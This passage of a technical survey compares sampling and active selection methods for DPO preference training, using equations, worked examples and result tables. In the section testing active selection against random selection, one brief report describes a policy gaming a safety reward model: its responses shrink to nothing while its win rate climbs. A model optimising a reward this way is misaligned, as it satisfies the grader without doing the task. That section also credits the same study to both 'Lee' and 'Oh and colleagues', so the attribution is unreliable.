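$\bar Z$ is a positive constant, so apart from the error term $T_2$, lowering the DPO loss raises the true objective as directly as possible. The theorem assumes that verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model, that true and implicit rewards stay between $-R$ and $R$, and that the implicit reward's gradient has a length of at most $G$. Then

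$$\|T_2\| \le \frac{0.1\,(1+e^{2R})\,G}{\bar Z}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta^* - \hat\Delta)^2\big]$$

The error shrinks quickly once the policy's reward gaps are nearly right. The guarantee is weak far from that point, because the factor $0.1(1+e^{2R})$ is 0.8 when $R$ is 1 but 298 when $R$ is 4. In the two-pair example, the correction restores the right sign but puts the second error at −5.7 instead of −2. The theorem also describes the average over unlimited labels, so it does not show how many labels a team would save.

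A separate result covers the noise in a finite set of labels. If some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the true reward exactly, then with enough labels the shortfall in $J$ is proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of labels, whatever the true reward is. The analysis also shows that a comparison is most informative when the two responses have nearly equal true rewards but affect the parameters very differently. PILAF's altered pairs tend to have larger gaps in true reward, so each label carries less information. Near the best policy, the exact scheme draws just enough extra altered pairs to offset this loss.

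### What the PILAF experiments found

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with a reward model simulating the annotator. Iterative DPO generates and labels a large set of responses before each round of training, while online DPO generates and labels responses at every training step. In the table, the objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the KL divergence, and higher is better. The second row also uses an exploration bonus from XPO, a method described below.

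| Sampling method | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Policy and reference model | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

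(The paper prints −8.96 for the second row's online objective, but its reward and KL figures give −8.07.)

PILAF achieved the best objective value in both settings. In the iterative setting, about three quarters of its advantage over ordinary sampling came from staying closer to the reference model, and the rest came from higher reward. In the online setting, the two methods reached almost the same reward, but PILAF had a much lower KL divergence. PILAF also did better when training started from a policy overfitted to old data. In that test, the policy trained with ordinary sampling kept drifting from the reference model while its reward gains shrank.

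In iterative DPO, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards well before the end of training, and Feng and colleagues report a saving of over 40% in annotation and computing costs. The saving in labels is easier to accept than the saving in computing, because a PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much computation to generate as an ordinary one. Generating 60% as many pairs therefore still takes 90% of the computation, although training is shorter. A team using large batches would also have to know in advance that it could buy fewer labels, because the program labels each batch before training on it. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, so the experiment does not show how much PILAF would save with human annotators.

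### A similar sampler with a proof about speed

Shi, Zhou and Du (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, had already proposed nearly the same sampler. Their practical version mixes ordinary on-policy pairs with pairs drawn from

$$\pi^{3/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1/2} \quad\text{and}\quad \pi^{1/2}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/2}$$

after normalisation. These are PILAF's formulas with $\beta$ set to 0.5, so when training uses a $\beta$ of 0.1 they alter the policy much more. In the example with two responses they give (0.89, 0.11) and (0.67, 0.33). The method also needs an estimate of the largest reward gap to decide how often to use the altered pairs.

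Their theorems concern the number of training updates, not labels. They study a model that stores a separate number for each response, with rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients calculated over all pairs. If the sampler picks every response equally often, the error in any reward gap after $T$ updates is at most $0.588^T$. With their mixed sampler, it is at most $0.611^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, the two bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002. They also built a case with three responses where the equal sampler cannot converge at the faster rate, so the difference between the samplers in this setting doesn't come only from loose bounds.

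With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues proved only that a modified version of the mixed sampler reduces the error to about 14 times the noise level, provided the noise is small. They also link their theory to ordinary DPO only by analogy. On-policy sampling does not pick every response equally often, and they treat it as equivalent only after changing the theory's starting distribution over responses.

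They then trained language models for three rounds on two sets of prompts, with a reward model as the annotator. The table shows how often the trained model beat the starting model on test prompts, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Source of the pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| Both from the policy | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
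| One from each | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

The abstract highlights a gain of 7.4 percentage points on Safe-RLHF, which is the mixed sampler's gain over pairs from the reference model. Most of that gain came from sampling from the current policy instead of the reference model, since the mixed sampler beats ordinary on-policy sampling by only 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF. On the other dataset, it beats on-policy sampling by 0.9 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

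### Rewarding exploration in the training loss

Altering the sampler helps less when the reference model hardly ever gives the best response, since PILAF and the mixed sampler still start from what the two models already write. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that ordinary on-policy sampling can fail badly in this situation. In their example there are only two possible responses, and the reference model almost never writes the better one. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, online DPO with one comparison per round can, with a fixed probability, stay well short of the best policy for

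$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. That is only 6 rounds when $\beta$ is 0.05, but over 130,000 when $\beta$ is 0.01. The problem is therefore serious when the team lets the policy move far from the reference model, which is also when it might hope to find new kinds of answers. The common setting of 0.1 lies outside the range of the proof, though what counts as a small $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards.

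XPO, the method Xie and colleagues propose, draws one response from the policy and one from the reference model, then adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

The reference model wrote the responses $\tilde y_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Because training minimises the loss, the term makes the reference model's typical answers less likely and leaves more probability for others. The DPO part of the loss limits this by penalising changes that contradict the labels. The idea comes from optimism, the reinforcement learning principle of acting on the most favourable view that fits the evidence so far. The policy earns a high reward if that view is right, and the next labels correct it if it is wrong. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes the effect as deliberately overestimating uncertain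 rewards so that the policy tries the responses they belong to.

Xie and colleagues proved that XPO's shortfall decreases roughly as $\sqrt{C/T}$. $C$ measures how well one ideal distribution could cover the responses of every policy the model could represent, and it is at most 2 in their two-response example. $C$ does not depend on whether the reference model covers those responses. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the best policy, that no policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's by more than a set factor, and that each round of training finds the exact minimum of the loss. The last assumption is hard to meet because the bonus makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks. The bound also grows exponentially with the largest possible reward.

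"Exploratory Preference Optimization" reports a test of XPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, in three rounds with large batches, against the same procedure without the exploration bonus. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers the answers to those of a strong baseline, XPO scored 29.4% against 27.3%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, it scored 27.2 against 24.9. According to the paper, however, a new random seed can change either result by three or four points, which is more than the bonus gained. Another team had trained a model on the best and worst of eight responses, which took four times as many generated responses. That model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7%) and lower on Arena-Hard (23.1).

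Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, independently arrived at almost the same bonus, but their method, SELM, handles the responses differently. For each prompt in an existing dataset, the latest policy writes one new answer, a small ranking model compares it with the dataset's two answers, and the best and worst of the three become the training pair. If the new answer is neither, the pair contains nothing the policy wrote. After each round the new policy also becomes the reference model, so the bonus discourages what the policy wrote in the previous round.

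Zhang and colleagues prove that SELM's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$. They credit the proof technique to XPO and say that the proof applies to a version of SELM closer to XPO than the one they ran.

SELM's gains on AlpacaEval 2 come mostly from iterative DPO. SELM raised the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, from 8.0% to 24.3%, but the same procedure without SELM's exploration bonus reached 22.2%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.7% with the bonus and 33.2% without it, and the version without it had reached 33.9% a round earlier. The bonus added about two points or less for both models, much as in XPO's experiment. A very small bonus weight $\alpha$ gave about the same results as plain DPO, and a large one made the method less effective.

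*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that the existing formulation of such bonuses can fail to be optimistic once the objective includes the usual KL penalty, and proposes a more general bonus. Gains on a chat benchmark can't show whether a bonus works as intended, since it could improve the scores without making the policy try more unfamiliar responses.

### On-policy and mixed sampling in recent work

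Two recent results conflict on how much on-policy data matters. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B with DPO on responses from aya-3B instead of its own. The gains over the starting model were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative, whereas training on its own responses had improved it in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. That is plausible, but aya-3B is a much smaller model, so this comparison does not fully separate authorship from quality.

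*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy responses help most on reasoning tasks with a correct answer, while responses from other models help more on general tasks. Mixing the two consistently beat using either alone. One possible reason is that a model's own attempts at a maths problem show its mistakes, while open-ended writing benefits from styles the model would not produce by itself.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains why on-policy DPO often works well without an exploration bonus. If the first batch is large enough, the update moves the policy closer to the best one. The next batch then contains more of the responses that the best policy would give, which makes its labels more informative. With Bradley-Terry verdicts and linear rewards, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ from the starting model's responses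 alone takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, where $C$ measures how poorly policies within a distance $R$ of the best one cover its responses. On-policy DPO needs about $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, whichever is larger. If $C$ is 1,000, $R$ is 4 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, then, ignoring constants, learning from the starting model's responses alone takes 100,000 labels and on-policy DPO takes about 3,700.

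This is compatible with XPO's negative example, because the first batch must contain about $C$ labels, and $C$ can be enormous if the starting model almost never gives the best response. Kim and colleagues therefore also analyse a mixed sampler, which takes half its responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed before training to cover every direction in which rewards could vary. This sampler needs only two rounds, and the number of labels no longer depends on $C$. However, computing the fixed distribution requires solving a problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which nobody can do for ordinary text. Kim and colleagues also advise against replacing the reference model with the latest policy after each round, as SELM does, because the changes compound and can concentrate the policy on a single response.

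All these guarantees assume the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, with unlimited labels and a sampler that can produce every response, the choice of sampler affects how quickly DPO reaches the best policy but not which policy it reaches. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show that when preferences do not fit the model, the sampler can also affect which policy is reached. They mainly study identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that scores each response by its average chance of beating a response from the sampler.

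How often the sampler produces each response can change which one IPO ranks first. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits these figures. If the sampler produces all three responses equally often, B wins 60% of its comparisons on average and A wins 57%, counting a match between identical responses as half a win. IPO then ranks B first, although people prefer A to both alternatives. If the sampler produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%, A's average is 56% and B's is 50%, so IPO ranks A first.

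Chen and colleagues proved that every fixed sampler makes this kind of mistake for some set of preferences, but that whenever one response beats all the others, some sampler ranks it first. The samplers in their proof favour the better responses, as a well-trained policy tends to do. But for many kinds of preferences, sampling the top responses more often also widens the gaps between their probabilities, so the trained policy gives less varied answers.

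## Selecting by the model's own entropy and reward gap

A team can also generate responses from the policy as usual, then rank the results by numbers the policy computes about its own output. This needs no second model and no change to the training loss. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposed two such numbers for DPO: the entropy of the policy's responses to a prompt, and the gap between the implicit rewards of two responses.

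### How the two scores work

Entropy applies to a prompt, and measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible responses:

$$H(x) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \pi(y_n \mid x)$$

The exact entropy is an average over every possible response, so the program estimates it by sampling $N$ responses (eight in the experiments) and averaging their negative log probabilities. A factual question that the policy almost always answers in the same words has an entropy near zero. A request for a poem might have an entropy of 60, because any particular poem is very unlikely. High entropy can therefore simply reflect an open-ended prompt. The score also grows with length, because a response's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. Twenty tokens with log probabilities of −1 give a score of 20, while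 a hundred tokens at −0.5 give 50, even though the policy assigns a higher probability to each token in the longer response.

Entropy contains no information about whether the policy agrees with the annotator, so Muldrew and colleagues added a score for pairs, the size of the implicit reward gap:

$$\big|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)\big|$$

Pairs with the largest gaps go to the annotator first. In the experiment on summarising Reddit posts, one round with both scores went as follows:

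1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random and sample eight responses to each to estimate its entropy.
2. Keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy.
3. Have the current policy write two responses to each of these prompts, and compute their reward gap.
4. Send the 128 pairs with the largest gaps to the annotator.
5. Reset the policy to its starting weights and train it with DPO on all the labels so far.

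Selecting by both entropy and reward gap takes about 544 generated responses per label. Ranking by the gap alone, starting from 2,048 random prompts, takes 32, and random selection takes two.

Suppose four pairs remain after step 3 and the budget covers two labels. Multiplying each log ratio by $\beta$, which was 0.2 in the experiments, might give this ranking:

| Pair | Log ratio of first response | Log ratio of second response | Reward gap | Predicted chance of the favourite | Weight if the annotator agrees | Weight if the annotator disagrees |
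|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | −3 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| B | −3 | 7 | 2.0 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| C | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| D | 6 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 52% | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The selector sends A and B to the annotator. The last two columns give the weight of the DPO update under each verdict. The two labels have a combined weight of 1.83 if the annotator rejects both of the policy's predictions, but only 0.17 if the annotator confirms both, in which case the team has paid for labels that barely change the policy. Labels on C and D would have a combined weight of around 1 either way.

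### The original results

Muldrew and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to finish film reviews positively, and a Pythia model with 805 million to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives win rates averaged over nine runs, measured against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit posts.

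| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Reward gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

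The standard errors are mostly around one percentage point. The methods tied at 128 labels, which is expected for the reward gap because every implicit reward is zero before training. After that, selecting by the gap did better than random selection. On reviews, it reached a win rate of 82% with 256 labels. Random selection would need roughly 450 labels to reach that level, assuming its win rate rose steadily between the measured points. On summaries, 384 labels chosen by the gap did slightly better than 512 random ones. Entropy alone was hardly distinguishable from random choice, and adding it to the gap helped only on reviews, so Muldrew and colleagues recommended the gap by itself.

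They also compared the policy's predictions with GPT-4's verdicts on the chosen pairs. Predictions were spread fairly evenly in random batches, while batches chosen by the reward gap contained many confident but wrong predictions. This fits their explanation that the method works by finding the policy's mistakes.

### Why some methods seek large gaps and others small ones

Averaged over the annotator's possible verdicts, the DPO update for a pair is proportional to the difference between the true chance that a response wins and the chance the policy predicted. Four cases show what a label can teach:

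| Case | Predicted chance | True chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | 95% | 10% | 85 points |
| Near tie, but annotators have a clear preference | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Near tie, and annotators are split | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Confident and right | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The policy learns the most from correcting a confident mistake, so methods designed to find mistakes select pairs with large reward gaps. Methods designed to reduce uncertainty instead select pairs with small gaps, where the policy's prediction is least certain. In both cases, how much the policy will learn from a pair is uncertain, because the true probability that one response is preferred over the other is unknown before labelling.

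Muldrew and colleagues argue that large gaps produce strong updates early in training, when the policy is still often wrong. How often it must be wrong follows from the weights. If the gap is $g$ and the annotator contradicts the prediction with probability $q$, the average weight is

$$q\,\sigma(g) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-g)$$

An exact tie has a weight of 0.5 whatever the label. A pair with a larger gap has a higher average weight only if $q$ is above one half, meaning the policy's confident predictions are wrong more often than right. This condition is hard to meet, and selecting by the gap probably also works for another reason. Two responses with almost the same reward are often almost the same text, so the policy learns little from a label on them. Choosing large gaps avoids such pairs.

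The formula also shows why the score can become less useful during training. At a gap of 3, the average weight is 0.41 if the policy is wrong about 40% of such pairs, but only 0.14 if it is wrong about 10%. As the policy improves, more of its large gaps are correct, and more of the labels go to confirming them. The score therefore works best between the first round, when all gaps are zero, and the point where the policy's confident predictions are reliable. On film reviews, the advantage over random selection fell from six points at 256 labels to two at 768, though random selection was then near 90%, which left little room for improvement. On summaries, the advantage was still growing at 512 labels, when the policy was beating the human summaries only 60% of the time.

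Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labelling near ties. They estimate a confidence interval for each reward gap and consider both its position and its width. An interval from 1 to 5 is wide, but the order of the two responses is already clear. An interval from −0.3 to 0.5 is much narrower but includes zero, so the order is still uncertain and that pair needs the label. APO, the selector of Das and colleagues, uses only the width and would choose the first pair.

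Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair in the pool correctly with high probability. They prove a bound on the number of labels needed, which depends on the true reward gaps in the pool, and show that its main term is close to the best possible when those gaps are bounded. In their analysis, halving a pair's true gap roughly quadruples the labels needed to settle its order. Under this aim, misordering two nearly equal answers is as bad as misordering a good answer and a terrible one. A team that cares about the policy's average reward could therefore use many labels on distinctions that hardly affect it.

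### What labelled datasets show about the gap

Two studies that filter already labelled pairs reach opposite conclusions. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps and report that training on them beat training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of cases. They use the signed gap, which is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. The smallest values therefore belong to pairs where the scoring model most strongly favoured the rejected response, and near ties have larger values. Their argument that the update is largest at a gap of zero holds only among gaps of zero or more, because negative gaps produce even larger updates.

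Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found that confidently wrong pairs were the worst to train on. They scored labelled pairs with a small model given a little DPO training, then trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs of each kind. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4.

| Dataset | Random | Confident and right | Near tie | Confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 46.50% | 30.75% | 43.00% | 19.75% |
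| Helpful and harmless chat | 84.25% | 92.25% | 81.25% | 32.00% |
| UltraFeedback | 82.86% | 89.81% | 77.14% | 37.02% |

Deng and colleagues blame noisy labels. When a confident prediction and a label disagree, either can be wrong, so choosing the most extreme disagreements in an already labelled dataset tends to pick out its bad labels. They also found that implicit reward gaps correlated only weakly with those of a strong separate reward model, so a large implicit gap is poor evidence that one response is much better.

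This may be why the same kind of pair helped Muldrew and colleagues, who bought fresh labels from GPT-4. In their check on 50 pairs, GPT-4 repeated its verdict more than 90% of the time, so a disagreement was more likely to be the policy's mistake. The conflict with Qi and colleagues is harder to resolve. Deng and colleagues' 2,000 pairs are only 2% to 3% of these datasets, so they trained on more extreme disagreements than a 10% cut would give, which may explain part of the conflict.

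Before labelling, a selector can't distinguish pairs the model confidently gets right from pairs it confidently gets wrong, because both have large absolute reward gaps. Deng and colleagues observed that the training loss falls about equally fast on both kinds of pair, even though the resulting models were very different. They think this similarity in loss might explain the appeal of the absolute gap.

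### Letting the policy label its confident pairs

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, use the same reward gap in the opposite direction. Their method, ADPO, sets a threshold, 1.5 in the main experiment, which corresponds to a predicted chance of 82%. If a pair's gap is below the threshold, the annotator labels it. If the gap is above the threshold, the policy's own prediction serves as a "pseudo-label" and training treats it like any other label. In the four-pair example, C and D would go to the annotator, and the policy would label A and B itself. (One equation in the preprint prints this rule the wrong way round, but its text and label counts match the version given here.)

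The theory behind ADPO uses a different measure of uncertainty from ADPO itself. It covers a companion algorithm, APPO, which assumes linear rewards and computes almost the same quantity as APO's selection score. This quantity shrinks as similar pairs are labelled, and APPO asks for a label only when it is large. Ji and colleagues prove that if the best response to every prompt beats all the others by at least $\Delta$, APPO needs on the order of $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many prompts arrive. ADPO's reward gap does not depend on label coverage in this way. Two equally good responses should keep a gap near zero however much data the policy has, so ADPO would keep requesting labels for them. Ji and colleagues say that their theory does not apply to ADPO.

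The ADPO experiments used Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter chat model, and a dataset of about 62,000 labelled pairs. The label count includes only the labels ADPO would have requested. The score is an average over six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

| Method | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
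| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 43,000 | 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels, but ordinary DPO also did almost as well when stopped early. Without the pseudo-labels, choosing near ties did no better than taking pairs in the usual order. These results support training on the policy's confident predictions more than they support labelling near ties.

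Even that support is uneven, since ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than full DPO on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but averaged 0.3 points lower on the other five benchmarks. With a threshold of 1, the method requested only 16,000 labels, and the model scored 20.4 on grade-school maths problems, down from 27.9 before preference training. The policy may have lost some mathematical ability by relying more heavily on its own labels.

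### Estimating uncertainty with dropout

A small reward gap does not show whether the policy's uncertainty is epistemic. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, try to isolate the epistemic part with dropout, which switches off a random part of a network. Running the policy several times with different parts switched off gives several estimates of each token's log probability. The mean is $\mu_t$, the standard deviation $s_t$ measures how much they disagree, and the bounds on a response's log probability are

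$$\sum_t \big(\mu_t \pm \kappa\, s_t\big)$$

where $\kappa$ sets the width of the interval.

The program converts these bounds into upper and lower bounds on each response's win rate against responses from the starting model. To score a prompt, it takes the highest upper bound among the policy's responses and subtracts the highest lower bound. If the policy's best response would win between 55% and 65% of the time on one prompt and between 40% and 85% on another, the scores are 0.10 and 0.45, so the program selects the second prompt for labelling. The annotator then compares the response with the highest upper bound to a random response from the starting model.

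If every dropout run predicts a win rate of 50%, this score is zero, whereas a method that selects pairs with small reward gaps would treat the pair as highly uncertain. Mehta and colleagues apply dropout in a single layer near the end of the network, so the runs share nearly all their weights and probably make many of the same mistakes. Separately trained reward models in an ensemble would have fewer mistakes in common. The interval also widens with each extra token, which favours prompts with long answers.

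Mehta and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler setting with smooth reward functions. If the rewards are linear in $d$ features, the shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks roughly as $d \log T/\sqrt{T}$ with the number of labels $T$. The language-model version only approximates the algorithm in that proof. They tested this version on GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, and found that it beat random selection later in training. They describe the results as somewhat noisy, with high standard errors, because they had the resources for only a few repeated runs.

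One of their tasks used questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with labels that ranked correct answers above empty ones and empty answers above wrong ones. The policy trained with their method left answers empty more often when it would have been wrong. It still rarely left answers empty, because a policy that almost never writes an empty answer gives the annotator few chances to reward one.

### A larger test against random selection

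Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested the two-score method of Muldrew and colleagues on newer models and found no consistent gain in win rate. Their policies were Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The annotators ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, to three versions of GPT-5, and the same annotator also judged the results. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. Each selector received the same number of labels.

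Across the 27 combinations of task, annotator and policy, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but with GPT-5 annotators random selection did better in all six combinations, sometimes by a wide margin. The table gives mean win rates against the starting model and standard deviations over three runs.

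| Task | Annotator | Policy | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% ± 2.9 | 78.5% ± 5.2 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% ± 1.2 | 66.4% ± 1.0 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% ± 2.2 | 65.1% ± 3.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% ± 0.1 | 49.0% ± 0.9 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% ± 2.7 | 51.6% ± 1.4 |
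| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% ± 1.3 | 49.1% ± 1.5 |

Oh and colleagues also measured each policy's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training for one annotator damaged its other abilities, which it sometimes did. When they trained Gemma-2B on preference labels from Beaver, a reward model for safety, its responses shrank until all 16 sampled ones were empty, while its win rate rose above 70%.

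Active selection looked most useful in such fragile cases. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points with Beaver and 12.4 with DeBERTa under random selection, but changed by less than half a point under active selection. Results varied widely between runs, however. The Beaver result for random selection, −9.55 with a standard deviation of 15.90, is about what three runs would give if one lost 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing, so the apparent protection from active selection may reflect a single collapsed run. Accuracy also collapsed in some cases under active selection on UltraFeedback. With DeBERTa as the annotator, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection.

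Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much before preference training that it mainly adjusts their style. If so, almost any pair the current policy writes is useful, and random selection provides variety without extra computation. That would explain a tie better than it explains the losses with GPT-5. Another possible cause is that selecting for large gaps fills the training data with extreme pairs, some of which the model already ranks correctly. Lin and colleagues object more generally that scores like these do not directly account for how a label would change the policy.

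Muldrew and colleagues also stopped at 768 labels, while the settings Oh and colleagues used suggest about 10,000 per run, if the program used each labelled pair for four updates. Any early advantage could have faded by then. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, on two datasets, with models of at most seven billion parameters. They tested entropy and the gap together, so their results do not directly cover the gap-only version that Muldrew and colleagues recommended.

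### What a label would have to cost

On an Nvidia H200 processor, each cycle of selection and training took 180.93 seconds with active selection, about 20.2 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection. Oh and colleagues consider the extra time hard to justify. Whether it is justified depends on the price of a label and how many labels the method saves.

Suppose active selection reaches the same quality with a fraction $s$ fewer labels. If computing costs $c_A$ per label with active selection and $c_R$ with random selection, the two cost the same overall when the price of a label is

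$$p = \frac{(1-s)\,c_A - c_R}{s}$$

If an H200 rents for $3 an hour and each cycle covers a batch of 64 labels, the batch size in the experiments, then $c_A$ is about 0.24 cents and $c_R$ about 0.01 cents. The paper defines a cycle as covering a batch but heads the column "s/query", so the table also includes the case where a cycle yields only one label.

| Labels saved | Break-even price, 64 labels per cycle | Break-even price, one label per cycle |
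|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.22 | $14.18 |
| 10% | $0.02 | $1.28 |
| 40% | $0.003 | $0.21 |

With 64 labels per cycle, the extra computing for 10,000 labels costs about $22. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human judgement, active selection would pay for itself by saving even 1% of the labels. With AI labels at less than a cent each, a 10% saving would not cover the extra computing. The break-even label price rises in proportion to the cost of running the policy, so for a model 30 times as expensive to run, it would be about $0.60 at a 10% saving. If the method saves no labels, as in most of the comparisons by Oh and colleagues, it loses money whatever the label price.

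## The language model as its own reward model: selecting by gradients

Entropy and the reward gap describe only what the policy currently predicts. ActiveDPO, by Lin and colleagues, instead uses the policy's gradients to estimate what the policy would learn from a label. The policy generates the responses and supplies the implicit reward, and its parameters also determine which pairs count as different from those already labelled.

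A gradient is a list with one number for each parameter of the model. Each number is the rate at which some quantity, here the implicit reward of a response, changes as that parameter increases. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's part of the implicit reward contributes:

$$\nabla \hat r(x,y) = \beta\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Subtracting the gradients of the two responses in a pair gives their gradient difference:

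$$\varphi = \nabla \hat r(x,y_1) - \nabla \hat r(x,y_2)$$

This is also the direction of the DPO update. Training on the label moves the parameters along $\varphi$ if the annotator picks $y_1$, and the opposite way if the annotator picks $y_2$. The program can therefore compute the line along which the label will move the policy before anyone labels the pair, but not which way or how far. Gradient differences also exist before any preference training, when every implicit reward is zero, so ActiveDPO can rank pairs in the first round.

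### One round of ActiveDPO

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the program forms pairs from them.
2. The program computes the gradient of the implicit reward for each response, then the gradient difference for each pair.
3. It gives each pair the selection score below, where the sum runs over the pairs already chosen. At the start of each round, it recomputes the gradients of those earlier pairs with the current policy.

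$$\sqrt{\varphi^\top V^{-1} \varphi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \varphi_s \varphi_s^\top$$

4. It picks the pair with the highest score, adds that pair to $V$, and scores the rest again, until the batch is full.
5. The annotator labels the batch.
6. The policy trains on the new labels with DPO and then writes the responses for the next round.

The formula is the one Das and colleagues use in APO, with gradients in place of a fixed description of each comparison.

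Suppose the model has only two parameters, $V$ starts as the identity matrix, and three pairs have the gradient differences $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.8, 0.5)$ and $c = (0, 0.9)$. Their squared scores are:

| Pair | At the start | After choosing $a$ | After choosing $a$ and $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1.00 | chosen | chosen |
| $b$ | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| $c$ | 0.81 | 0.81 | chosen |

The program picks $a$ first. Adding it to $V$ doubles the entry for the first parameter, which halves that parameter's contribution to later scores. The score of $b$ drops to $0.64/2 + 0.25 = 0.57$, because a label on $b$ would mostly change the first parameter, which $a$ already covers. The score of $c$ stays at 0.81, so the program picks $c$ next. Ranking the pairs once by their initial scores would have chosen $a$ and $b$.

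The selection is specific to the model because the gradients depend on its parameters. The same pair produces different gradient differences for two different policies, and what counts as already covered also differs. Lin and colleagues use this model-specific selection to address the different needs they saw in their two copies of Gemma-2B.

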